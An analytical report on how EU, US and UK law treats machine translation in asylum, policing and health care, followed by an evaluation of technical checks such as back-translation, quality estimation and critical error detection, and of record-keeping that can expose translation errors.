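A system on the list can still avoid high-risk status if it meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website. The condition that matters most for translation is that the provider intends the system to perform "a preparatory task to an assessment" on the list. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, can never qualify for this exemption.

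EU laws begin with recitals, which explain the binding articles and help courts interpret them. Recital 53 of the AI Act gives "translation of initial documents" as an example of a preparatory task. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, such tasks are exempt because their output has a very low impact on the assessment that follows.

The exemption makes sense for some documents. Suppose an applicant hands in forty pages of Tigrinya, including school certificates, bus tickets and letters from relatives. The caseworker can use a rough translation to find the three pages that matter, and a human translator can then translate those properly. An error in translating a bus ticket would do little harm. The exemption is harder to defend when nobody orders the human translation and the rough one is used as evidence.

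The Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned businesses that the exemption could be narrower than many of them expected. For translation, however, the Commission exempts more than the recital does. It includes systems that translate transcripts of asylum interviews, which are usually the central evidence in a claim and hardly "initial documents". The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page of its online help service for the Act, gives the same example.

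The draft treats similar tools differently depending on where officials use them:

| Tool | Classification in the draft | Consequence for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Translates asylum interview transcripts for the file | On the list, but exempt as a preparatory task | Must document its reasoning and register the system |
| Highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements | On the list, but exempt as a narrow procedural task | Must document its reasoning and register the system |
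| Identifies differences that bear on an applicant's credibility | High-risk | Must meet all the high-risk requirements |
| Transcribes court hearings | Not on the list | No high-risk requirements and no registration |

The Commission accepts that errors in a court transcript may affect fundamental rights, but says this doesn't put the software on the list. By the same reasoning, a system that only translated testimony for a judge would probably be off the list too, and its provider would not even have to register it.

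### An asylum statement under the test

Suppose again that a woman writes in Pashto that she escaped an attack alone. She applies for asylum in an EU country, and the asylum office translates her statement with a product made for that purpose, which changes "I" to "we". The product is on the list because it helps the office examine her claim. It does not profile her, because it does not judge her character or behaviour. Its status therefore depends on whether translating her statement is a preparatory task.

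The provider has a good argument that it is, because the translation comes before the assessment and makes no recommendation, and a human official decides the claim. The Commission also says that a provider who meets one of the four conditions needs no separate assessment of the system's risk, even if "certain risks might remain".

However, the same guidelines say that the conditions must be read together with the article's general requirement that the system should not materially influence the outcome. A preparatory task is supposed to have very little impact, but this woman has no documents, so her statement is nearly all the evidence. The official will judge her by the English or German wording and may never see anything else. On this reading, translating a bus ticket is preparatory but translating her account of the attack is not, although the software does the same thing to both. A provider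 has to classify the whole product before selling it, without knowing which documents an office will use it to translate.

A second difficulty is that the Commission limits its own example. A translation system loses the exemption if it introduces "elements not contained in the applicant's statements". The word "we" introduces companions the woman never mentioned. But the limit probably covers systems designed to add material, such as explanations or legal arguments, and no provider intends to mistranslate pronouns. If one accidental addition were enough to lose the exemption, no translation system could qualify, because they all make mistakes.

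The draft does not settle some cases that fall between these readings. A provider might know from its own tests that its product often changes pronouns in Pashto and sell it for Pashto anyway, and the draft sets no error rate at which the exemption would end. An office might also tell a chatbot to make a confused statement clearer, and the chatbot might add a "because" or a "then" that the applicant never wrote. That addition would be made on purpose, and it could turn two separate events into cause and effect.

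The answer also depends on how the translation is used next. The Commission treats linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A translation tool is therefore part of a high-risk system if its output goes into software that looks for contradictions bearing on credibility, but it keeps its exemption if a caseworker looks for the same contradictions. The woman faces the same danger in both cases, and perhaps a greater one in the second, because the high-risk rules then don't require anyone to assess the tool's accuracy.

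An office could also buy a translator from one company and a tool that highlights word-for-word differences from another. Each could be exempt on its own. If the office used one after the other, the caseworker would see "I" and "we" side by side. The Commission says that providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting up a system, but it is less clear who would be responsible when two companies sell ordinary products and an office combines them.

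### Remaining duties and the postponement

A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before it sells the system or puts it into service. It must describe the system's purpose, say which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile people. National authorities can ask for this document, reclassify the system and order corrections. They can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

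The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database. An applicant's lawyer cannot look up the entry for an asylum translation tool, because Article 49(4) of the Act puts entries for policing, migration and asylum in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. In July 2026 the EU also shortened the entries for exempted systems in every area, so providers no longer have to summarise why the system is exempt or list the countries where they offer it. In recital 22, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers call registration "crucial" for public accountability but say that simpler entries are more proportionate.

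These classification rules do not apply yet. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers Article 6, including its exemption and documentation duty. Lawmakers explained in recital 40 that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that applying the rules on time would have raised costs too much.

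A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. If public authorities are meant to use the system, its providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An asylum office that bought a high-risk system in late 2026 could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before the requirements applied, provided its design did not change significantly.

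One duty already applies even when a caseworker uses a free translation website. Organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", considering the people on whom the AI is used. The July amendments softened this duty, and the law now states that organisations need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. An asylum office could still use the duty as a reason to teach caseworkers that a fluent translation can be wrong.

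A separate duty might help readers to recognise machine translations. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate text must mark the output in a form that other software can detect, and those with systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning are exempt. A translation changes the words but is supposed to keep the meaning, so translation companies can argue that they are exempt. That exemption would be odd, because the translations that most need a mark are the ones that changed the meaning. A mark would also help only if it remained when someone copied the text into a letter or case file.

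The Commission's guidelines are not a firm basis for planning either. The Commission published them in May, three months later than expected, and only as a draft. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte wrote in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, and that there was no formal timetable for adopting the final guidelines. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected the final version by the end of 2026.

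### The rights of criminal suspects in the EU

Directive 2010/64/EU, which is much older than the AI Act, protects suspects who do not understand the language of the proceedings. It does not mention machine translation, and it applies regardless of what kind of system produced a text. Suspects have a right to interpretation during police questioning and in court, and to written translations of essential documents, which always include decisions to detain them, charges and judgments. The state must pay for the interpretation and translation even if the suspect is convicted.

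The directive requires translation or interpretation good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and in particular to let suspects know the case against them and defend themselves. Suspects must be able to complain about its quality. Governments must take concrete measures to ensure quality and must try to set up registers of independent, qualified translators and interpreters. Police and courts must record that an interpreter helped with an interview.

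*IS*, a 2021 Court of Justice case from Hungary, concerned a Turkish-born Swedish citizen whom police had questioned through an interpreter. The file did not show how the police had chosen the interpreter, whether anyone had checked the interpreter's skills, or whether the interpreter and the suspect understood each other. The Court held that national courts must be able to review the quality of interpretation, and that they could not try someone in their absence if poor interpretation had left that person unaware of the accusation.

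It would be hard to satisfy this ruling with an app that kept no record of its output. The directive does not expressly forbid machine translation, so a police force could still argue that a machine-translated charge sheet was good enough, especially if a linguist had checked it. The force would have to defend the translation itself, even if the AI Act classed the software as low-risk or left it off the list.

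The directive also has gaps. It covers suspects and defendants, so an asylum applicant or a witness cannot rely on it. It excludes some minor offences, such as many traffic offences, until a case reaches a criminal court. The right to complain is of limited use to people who do not know that the translation was wrong.

### American rules on decisions and documents

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the White House budget office sets AI policy for federal agencies. In memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024, the office presumed that AI affected people's rights when an agency used it to translate official communications that called for legally binding responses. The presumption also covered live translation of conversations that directly informed an agency's decision, if no competent interpreter or translator was present. Using CBP Translate to question a traveller at the border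 before deciding whether to admit them would have fitted this description well.

This trigger was better than the AI Act's in one respect, because it depended on the circumstances in which the software was used, including whether anyone present could catch a mistake, rather than on what its maker had intended. Agencies had to test such systems, assess their effects and monitor them, unless they obtained a waiver or documented that the presumption was wrong in a particular case.

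In April 2025 the budget office replaced the memo with M-25-21, which has a single category of "high-impact" AI. The main test is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their impact, train staff, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal.

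That test is awkward to apply to translation. A border officer could say that the principal basis for the decision was the traveller's answers and the officer's judgement of them, and that the software only translated. The traveller could reply that the officer knew those answers only through the software. The second argument seems better to me in substance, but an agency could easily write down the first.

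Neither memo covers state or local police, so the troopers who searched cars on American highways were outside both of them.

A translation can also be used as input to another AI system. Browning describes Asylum Text Analytics, which USCIS uses to scan the written accounts in asylum applications for shared language patterns that may indicate copied stories. Browning warns that this kind of system may discriminate against people with limited English. Machine translation could worsen this, because applicants who use the same program to translate accounts of similar experiences may get similar English sentences.

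Browning also argues that the United States lags behind the EU, whose AI Act treats migration as a high-risk area. The comparison is fair for software that scores or flags applicants, but much weaker for translation, because the Commission would exempt translation and some older American rules on documents are stricter than anything in the AI Act.

One of these concerns translations that people file in immigration cases. Under federal regulations, a foreign-language document sent to USCIS or an immigration court needs a full English translation, and the translator must certify that it is accurate and that they are competent to translate. Software cannot sign this certificate, but a helper who pastes a statement into an app can, and an official has no easy way to tell that the helper doesn't know Pashto. The rule is also one-sided, since USCIS required the certificate from applicants while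 instructing its own officers, in a manual, to read refugees' social media posts with Google Translate.

The clearest American rule, 45 CFR 92.201, covers health care. It took effect in July 2024 and applies to hospitals, insurers and other bodies that run health programmes with federal health funding. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The translator must be proficient in both written languages, so a monolingual manager's approval does not meet the requirement.

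This rule would almost certainly cover discharge instructions like those from Los Angeles in which "US" became the United States. Staff can apply it without knowing the other language or how the software works, because they can see from the English that they are sending out medical instructions or a consent form. The rule is harder to apply to incoming text, because a nurse with a letter in Somali cannot tell whether it contains technical or non-literal language until somebody translates it.

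American policy more broadly has moved towards less translation by people. On 1 March 2025 President Trump signed an order making English the official language. It revoked an order from 2000 that required federal agencies to plan services for people with limited English, but let agency heads decide whether to keep offering services in other languages. In July 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its earlier guidance on language access, encouraged agencies to cut non-essential multilingual services, and told them to consider the responsible use of AI and machine translation.

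An executive order cannot repeal a statute or, by itself, a regulation such as the health rule. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act still bars organisations that receive federal funding, including many police forces, from discriminating by national origin. The Supreme Court has applied it to a failure to help pupils who did not speak English. But the federal government now encourages agencies to use machine translation and gives them less guidance on when they need a person to translate.

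### Guidance and registers in Britain

The British government has relied mainly on guidance and existing regulators. Asked in Parliament about machine translation policy, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that most AI systems, including machine translation, are "best regulated at the point of use". The minister meant that the rules should depend on the setting in which people use a tool.

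Central government departments and some of the public bodies attached to them must publish records of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. This requirement is government policy, not statute. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public, with exemptions for matters such as national security. Police forces and local councils can choose whether to take part, so the requirement does not cover most of the British police officers and social workers whose use of machine translation researchers have studied.

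A translation system that a department bought for asylum interviews would probably need a record. A caseworker's own decision to use Google Translate would be much harder to capture, because no department chose or introduced the tool. Even a complete record would describe the system only in general, so a lawyer could not learn from it whether officials had used the system on a particular client's statement.

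One of the ten principles in the government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, is that civil servants should keep meaningful human control at the right stages, which includes having people validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. An asylum caseworker could follow this principle by reading the whole file and weighing the evidence before deciding. If the file contained a mistranslated statement, the caseworker could still rely on it, because this review doesn't include checking the translation.

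British rules on police interviews are firmer and resemble the EU directive, which Britain joined while it was an EU member. Under Code C of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, which applies in England and Wales, chief officers must arrange for suitably qualified, independent people to interpret for suspects and translate essential documents. In civil cases in England and Wales, a party who relies on a witness statement in another language must file the original, and the translator must certify the translation. Filing the original also preserves the text a linguist would need to find a mistake.

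### Light rules or strict ones

The best argument for light rules is that people often use machine translation when they would otherwise not communicate at all. If a hospital or detention centre had to complete a risk assessment before anyone could use an app, some staff would probably use one secretly on their own phones.

Strict rules also cost money that could pay for interpreters. Requiring human review of every page would slow down asylum claims, which also harms applicants. Regulating the software itself would apply the same accuracy test to every use, and a test that suits a consent form would be excessive for directions to the toilet. The minister's preference for regulating at the point of use is therefore sensible but incomplete.

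The person using a translation tool is often the one least able to judge the risk. If Parliament lets public bodies decide when these tools need oversight, and they leave the decision to their staff, a social worker using a phone to translate ends up deciding alone.

The exemption for preparatory tasks has a similar weakness. Regulating early steps lightly is reasonable if someone will catch their errors later. A badly sorted file causes little trouble because the caseworker can see that a passport is in the wrong folder. But a caseworker who reads only the translation cannot spot a mistranslation in the same way. The careful human assessment that is supposed to make the exemption safe may therefore rest on the error.

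A rule based on the type of text avoids some of these problems on both sides. It lets officials use an app for appointments and reassurance but requires a linguist for a witness statement, a charge sheet or a consent form. An official can usually recognise such a document without knowing the language or thinking of the tool as AI. The rule works less well for speech, because an official may not know at the start of a conversation what it will include. An officer may ask for a name and, two minutes later, hear something that amounts to a confession. M-24-10 handled live conversations better, because its trigger depended on whether the exchange informed a decision and whether a competent interpreter was present.

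## Technical checks for people who do not know the language

A rule that requires a competent linguist doesn't help an officer who can't reach one, so researchers have looked for checks that software can carry out. Most of these checks give officials something they can judge without knowing both languages, such as two English sentences, a score or a warning.

The usefulness of a check depends partly on the direction of translation. An officer who types a question in English knows what it should mean and can notice when a check returns something different, but a caseworker who reads an English translation of a Pashto statement doesn't know what the original says. The user experiments described below all tested people who had the English original, so they are weaker evidence about asylum statements than about letters, leaflets and officers' questions.

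### Back-translation

The simplest check is back-translation, which means translating the output back into the original language to see whether the meaning has changed. Many apps have a button that swaps the two languages, so the check takes a few seconds. In the Kansas case, "Can I search the car?" came back from Spanish as "Can I find the car?" If Trooper Wolting had seen that on his laptop, he would have had good reason to rephrase the question.

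A wrong translation can also produce the original sentence when translated back. For example, the Spanish for "United States" in the Los Angeles discharge note could correctly come back as "US", exactly what the doctor had typed. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) cites early research in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back as the original phrase.

Back-translation can also make a correct translation look wrong. Turkish has one pronoun for both sexes, so an official's "she will call you" may come back from Turkish as "he will call you".

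Oksanen measured how often back-translation hides mistakes, using safety instructions from farm machinery manuals. These instructions are very different from asylum law, but they also depend on small words such as "must" and "not". The test contained 5,332 planted errors in 24 languages, such as "must" weakened to "should", or 30 hours changed to 300. A small language model then translated the altered sentences back into English. Excluding removed conditions, which Oksanen assessed differently, 87% of the errors were visible in the English.

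Oksanen then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer. Its translation quality scores rose, but its English now revealed only 67% of the errors, and only 30% of the weakened obligations, down from 94%. Manuals repeat many sentences, and the trained model had probably learned the usual English wording so well that it wrote "must" even where the altered translation used a weaker word. When it translated unaltered text, it reproduced the English original word for word 21% of the time, up from 1%. Public offices also reuse standard wording, so an agency that trains a system on its own letters could get better translations but detect fewer errors with this check.

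Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) are more optimistic about current models in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. They translated 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages each and back into English, and an AI judge marked the differences. In a separate test with idioms, ambiguous sentences and other material that used to defeat round-trip translation, they found that models mostly reproduced awkward wording instead of repairing it. Oksanen's model behaved similarly before its special training, so the two findings are compatible. Translating a text back with a general-purpose system probably reveals most errors, but a specialised system may hide many.

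However, Skorobogat and colleagues wanted to rank translation models, while an official usually has to judge one sentence. A method that ranks models well can still be unreliable for a single sentence. Oksanen cites a comparison in which back-translation scores matched human ratings well for whole systems but only weakly for individual sentences.

The method is also least reliable for the languages in which officials most need it. In the test by Skorobogat and colleagues, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, returned an acceptable text 97% of the time on chains of well-resourced languages, but only 59% on the African and South American chains. The next best model reached 32% on those. A single round trip would be easier than a chain of four languages, but the difference between languages is still very large. When a text returns garbled, the user can't tell which translation damaged it, a limitation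 that *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark using the same method, acknowledges.

A caseworker who reads only English can't check an incoming Pashto statement by back-translation, because the result would be in Pashto, but the applicant could. If someone had played the Afghan woman's English statement back to her in Pashto before filing it, she might have noticed that the translation had added other people to her account. The software could still have restored her original "I" by accident and hidden the error, but this was probably the best chance of finding it without a linguist.

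### Quality estimation and the physician experiment

Quality estimation software, such as COMETQE, scores a translation against the source text without needing a human translation for comparison. Developers typically train it on translations that people have scored, so that it can predict scores for new ones. It can assess translations of both incoming and outgoing text, which makes it attractive for asylum work. But a single score doesn't show an official what is wrong, and COMETQE missed complete reversals of meaning in the Diplomacy experiment. Savoldi and colleagues add that ordinary users find numerical scores hard to interpret.

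Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, ran an early test of quality estimation and back-translation with people who might use them. They showed 65 physicians who knew no Chinese 28 English sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, each with Google's Chinese translation. The physicians decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence. They first did this without help, then 35 repeated the task with back-translations and 30 with quality estimates, which the researchers had converted from numbers into three plain descriptions.

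Bilingual physicians had already judged which translations were accurate and how much harm the others could do. The quality estimates improved decisions overall, on a measure that rewards confident correct answers and penalises confident mistakes. The back-translations did not significantly improve decisions overall, but physicians who saw them were much better at withholding dangerous translations. For example, 94% of them correctly withheld a mistranslated instruction for taking two antibiotics, compared with 53% of those who saw quality estimates. For a mistranslated sentence about surgeons draining the patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

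The estimates probably led to some of these mistakes. The software gave its top rating to two of the nine translations that could have caused moderate harm or worse.

On the other hand, the physicians who saw quality estimates were better at recognizing accurate translations. Back-translation seems to have made the other group more suspicious of all translations, perhaps because good Chinese sometimes came back as clumsy English. Wrongly rejecting a good translation is acceptable when a hospital can easily arrange a human one, but it can also do harm if the patient would otherwise go home with nothing in writing.

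Physicians who had seen back-translations in Mehandru and colleagues' study rated their confidence in using Google Translate in clinical work at an average of 1.6 out of 5. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, found that seeing back-translations made people more confident in what they were sending, although the translations were no better. The results may differ because Mehandru and colleagues deliberately chose difficult sentences, and 13 of the 28 translations were inaccurate. People's confidence depends on whether the back-translations look right, so an official who mostly sees ones that do could become overconfident.

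### Critical error detection

A quality score reflects both harmless awkwardness and dangerous changes of meaning. Critical error detection checks only for serious changes of meaning. The software compares the original with the translation and gives a yes-or-no result.

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested how well language models do this for translations from English into German. They used three sets of labelled sentence pairs: two from the WMT competitions of 2021 and 2022, and a third, SynCED-EnDe, with artificial errors that people had checked. They gave some models only instructions, or instructions with eight examples. In other tests, they had a model classify each sentence three times and combined the answers by vote. They also trained three of the models further on about 171,500 labelled pairs, and compared the results with those of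 language models that classify text but don't generate it.

The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every decision is right and about 0 for guessing:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of bad translations that the model flags, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of good translations it flags, and TN is the number it passes. The table gives the best score of each kind.

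| Test set | Instructions only, or with examples or voting | Further training | Models that only classify text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2021 | 0.42 (GPT-4o) | 0.51 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.46 (XLM-R-large) |
| WMT 2022 | 0.62 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.92 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.88 (mmBERT) |
| SynCED-EnDe | 0.97 (GPT-4o) | 0.95 (GPT-OSS-20B) | 0.81 (mmBERT, XLM-R-large) |

These models were nearly perfect or mediocre, depending on the test. Chopra and colleagues explain that the 2021 set contains subtler changes of meaning, and errors in asylum claims are often subtle too. Oksanen reports that the best system in the original 2021 competition scored 0.55, so the newer models showed no clear progress on that material, although the test sentences may have differed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

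The SynCED-EnDe scores are also higher because half the translations in the set are wrong. A detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences would score 0.76 on such a set. If only one sentence in a hundred contained an error, the same detector would score 0.32.

About 5.5% of the test translations in the 2022 set were bad. GPT-4o, given only a short instruction, seems to have caught nearly all of them, but its published scores imply that about two-thirds of its flags were false alarms.

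A detector can also miss a kind of error it was not instructed to look for. In their more detailed instructions, the researchers told the GPT models to check for errors involving toxic language, safety risks, names, negation or sentiment, and numbers, and to pass a translation if uncertain. A change from "I" to "we" doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. An asylum office would need a different list and might prefer the software to flag uncertain cases.

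Oksanen also trained the same small model to detect errors by comparing the English manuals directly with their translations. Training raised the share of planted errors it caught from 22% to 90%, again excluding removed conditions. The trained model found 98% of removed negations but only 62% of changed units. A simple rule that compared numbers and units in the source and translation caught the changed ones, but it also flagged harmless differences such as a different thousands separator. Offices could use the same kind of rule, which needs no AI, to check dates, sums of money and case numbers.

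Most of the detector's alerts that Oksanen checked on real Finnish translations were false, often because Finnish expresses the same thing differently. Finnish is also a far easier case than many languages in asylum work. *M-GATE* cites research in which language models that judged translations directly were inconsistent across languages, and most inconsistent for low-resource ones.

### Asking questions about the translation

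Another approach shows people what a mistake would change. In *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), a language model lists the facts in an English sentence, and another program removes any that the sentence doesn't support. A language model then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers them twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation of the output. If the answers differ, there may be an error.

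For example, a letter might say "You must report to the police station every Monday." The system could ask where the person has to report and how often. If the translation said "every month", the answers to the second question would be "every Monday" and "every month", and an official could see at once why the difference mattered. If the translation weakened "must" to "may", the answers to both questions could still match. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that the system has difficulty with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small".

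The check also depends on back-translation. Ki and colleagues expected that a good translation system would be unlikely to hide errors when translating back, and that at worst it would make the check too cautious. Oksanen's results suggest that back-translation is safer with a general system than with one trained on an office's own documents.

In a simulation with medical texts, the system's scores led to the right decision about accepting or rejecting a translation 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for a back-translation score and 63.77% for a leading quality estimation program. However, accepting almost every translation would probably have scored nearly as well. A rule that rejected a translation only after about five mismatched answers was right 74.19% of the time, and it could seldom have rejected anything, because the system asked an average of only 3.4 questions per passage.

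The same researchers then got better evidence by testing the idea on people. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) showed 73 English speakers 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information, half of them good enough to share. Participants decided whether they could safely give each one to a Spanish-speaking neighbour, first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback.

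| Feedback | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong ones (share of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Questions with both sets of answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

All the feedback improved people's decisions except the highlights, which did worst, presumably because they marked words in a language the participants couldn't read. The difference between questions and back-translation was too small to be statistically reliable, so an office with no special software loses little by using back-translation. Explanations changed more right decisions to wrong ones than any other kind of feedback, although participants rated them as helpful as the questions. People seem to check less when software gives them a verdict than when they have to compare two things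 themselves.

Even with the best feedback, participants were wrong in almost a quarter of cases, and most groups were worse at recognising bad translations than good ones. The errors were artificial, and Spanish was the only language tested. For incoming text, the software would have to answer questions using the foreign-language original, and in the *AskQE* experiments, answering across languages worked less well than answering in English.

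### Comparing systems

An official can also put the same text into a second translation tool and compare the results. This works better for incoming text than for outgoing text. A caseworker with two English versions of a statement can see that one reads "I was attacked" and the other "we were attacked". The comparison doesn't show which is right, but the caseworker can ask about the difference before treating the wording as evidence. Two Arabic versions of a letter will nearly always differ in wording, and an official who doesn't read Arabic can't tell whether the difference matters.

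Agreement between tools is less informative. Suppose each of two systems mistranslates 1% of sentences. If their errors are independent, both will mistranslate the same sentence only once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If both run the same model, they will mistranslate the same sentences, and the risk stays at 1% even when they agree. If half of each system's errors come from a shared weakness, agreement reduces the risk only to about 0.5%.

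Translation systems from different suppliers can make the same mistake, as DeepL and Microsoft did in the "sectioned" test. An official who compared only those two could have taken their agreement as confirmation that the translation was correct. A chatbot that checks its own translation may also miss an error, since whatever led it to choose the wrong word could also lead it to approve that word.

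Comparing systems also means giving confidential text to another company. If the text is a witness's account of abuse, entering it into a second free website may do more harm than an unnoticed translation error. An office could avoid this by buying two independent systems under contract, but few caseworkers could arrange that themselves.

### Plain-language editing

Officials can prevent some errors by editing the English before they translate it. Savoldi and colleagues count this as part of "machine translation literacy" and give short sentences as an example. Similarly, Oksanen describes an international standard for machinery instructions, ISO 20607, under which text should be easy to translate and contain no negatives or words that weaken an instruction.

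Editing the English first might have prevented several errors described earlier. The Los Angeles doctor could have written "ultrasound" instead of "US", and New York's planning department could have spelled out "City Planning Commission". A hospital could replace "you have been sectioned" with "The law says you must stay in hospital. You can ask a tribunal to let you leave." The Pennsylvania trooper who asked to "see" the luggage could have said "I want to open your bags and look inside. You can say no."

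Editing a text before translation costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error later. But it can change the legal meaning, so an office should have a lawyer approve simplified versions of its standard sentences. It also applies mainly to what officials write or say. An interviewer can ask short questions but can't edit the answers without changing the evidence.

### False alarms

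Some of these checks could run automatically and warn the official only when something seems wrong. The usefulness of the warnings depends heavily on how rare the errors are. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 sentences contain critical errors, and that a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the correct sentences. The number of flags is

0.80 × 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 8 + 49.5 ≈ 58

Only 8 of these 58 flags, or about one in seven, mark real errors, and the detector misses 2 other errors. The assumed false-alarm rate is realistic for a good detector, since Oksanen's trained model flagged 3.4% of unaltered text.

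The same detector gives very different results when errors are more or less common:

| Critical errors per 1,000 sentences | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 46 | 58% |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.8 | about 50 | 1.6% |

The top row resembles an earlier study that Mehandru and colleagues cite, in which 8% of the sentences Google translated into Chinese for emergency patients risked clinically significant harm. As translation improves and an office moves down the table, its staff have fewer errors to worry about but also less reason to take any particular warning seriously.

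If the office has a linguist, that person can read the 58 flagged sentences instead of all 1,000 and correct 8 of the 10 errors. This would suit letters and written statements, where a day's delay seldom matters.

An official without a linguist has a harder choice. A 300-sentence interview would produce about 17 flags, of which 2 or 3 would mark real errors. The official could stop to rephrase all 17 sentences, but that is tedious, and after a dozen false alarms many people would start dismissing the warnings. In the COVID-19 experiment by Ki and colleagues, participants tended to keep their original answers. Depending on the feedback, they kept a wrong answer in 15% to 26% of cases, although they had no other task and half the translations were unsafe.

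According to Savoldi and colleagues, people would rather be warned about doubtful translations than have the software block them, but they also need to know what to do next. A warning could tell the officer to rephrase the question or call an interpreter. The software could also use different thresholds for different texts. It could flag a message about a taxi time only when the detector was nearly certain of an error, but flag a consent form at the slightest sign of one.

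A check built into the app could easily become as routine as the translation itself. People who use a spellchecker soon stop thinking about it and treat a page without red lines as correct. In the same experiment, participants in the highlights group saw the message "AI did not detect any errors" whenever the software found nothing. An official might at first take this to mean only that one program had found no errors, but after a thousand such messages would probably take it to mean that the translation was correct.

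No single-session experiment can show whether this happens over a year of daily use. The consequences would be worst for languages in which the detector works badly, where it may give no warning simply because it can't detect the errors. A supplier could reduce that danger by having the app display "not checked" for any language in which nobody has tested the detector.

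## Records, audits and legal challenges that can expose errors

Most software checks help only if the official using the translation pays attention to them. Institutions can also look for errors later by keeping the original, letting someone challenge the translation, or paying a linguist to redo it. These later checks can fail if they start only when someone already suspects an error, if nobody gains from finding one, or if no record survives to check.

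In the Afghan pronoun case, for example, the woman had a great deal to gain and the documents survived, but nobody found the error until after the refusal.

| Check | Must someone already suspect an error? | Who gains from finding it? | Does a record survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label saying that software translated the text | No | The affected person or an opposing lawyer | Only if someone also keeps the original |
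| The affected person's consent | Yes, or they have no reason to refuse | The affected person | Rarely |
| Staff training and policies | Usually | Nobody in particular | Only if the policy requires one |
| Complaints and incident databases | Yes | The person complaining | Often only the complaint |
| Stored originals and recordings | No, but someone must decide to look | Depends on who has access | Yes |
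| Review by a linguist before use | No | The linguist, whose job it is | Usually |
| Appeals | Yes | A person who has lost | Sometimes |
| Exclusion of evidence | Yes | A defendant | Often, if police record the stop |
| Random retranslation | No | An independent auditor | Only if someone kept the original |

### Labels, consent and training

A useful label on a machine translation can be very short, for example: "Translated from Pashto with Google Translate on 3 March. No Pashto speaker has checked it. Original attached." Even before anyone finds an error, an official who knows that software translated a form can treat a contradiction in it as weaker evidence of lying. In *AA v SOSHD*, the judge learned only from a stray sentence that ChatGPT had been used, and a label would have been more reliable.

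Staff who forget that they used machine translation will also forget to label it, so it is better if the office's software adds the label automatically. But readers will soon ignore the labels if half the documents in a file carry one. An official might also dismiss an honest applicant's accurate statement as "only Google Translate". If the original is attached, a linguist can at least determine whether the translation is accurate.

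Asking people to agree to machine translation doesn't find errors, though it is considerate and tells them that software was used, which may help in a later appeal. The officer often has to ask through the same app, so the person may misunderstand this question as easily as a request to search a car. People who agree can't know how well the tool handles their dialect, and those who would rather refuse may face a long wait for an interpreter, perhaps in custody.

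Training rarely reveals particular errors, because staff can't learn to recognise mistranslations in a language they don't know. In the West Midlands survey, Orrego-Carmona and colleagues found that greater awareness of the risk did not lead to greater governance. Policies work better when they ask for actions that a manager can verify by checking a sample of files, such as saving the original, naming the tool, and getting a linguist for every witness statement. A manager can't verify in this way whether staff followed an instruction to use machine translation carefully.

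### Complaints and stored originals

Few translation errors lead to complaints, for the reasons given earlier, and officials who discover their own mistake have a reason to keep quiet. Incident databases miss errors for the same reasons. Complaints and incident databases can still help explain how an error happened, but they cannot provide an error rate.

To check a translation later, an office needs to keep the original text or recording, the exact translation, the date and the name of the tool. The date matters because suppliers can replace a model without telling users. For speech, the office should keep the recording as well as the software's transcript, since the error may have started in the transcript.

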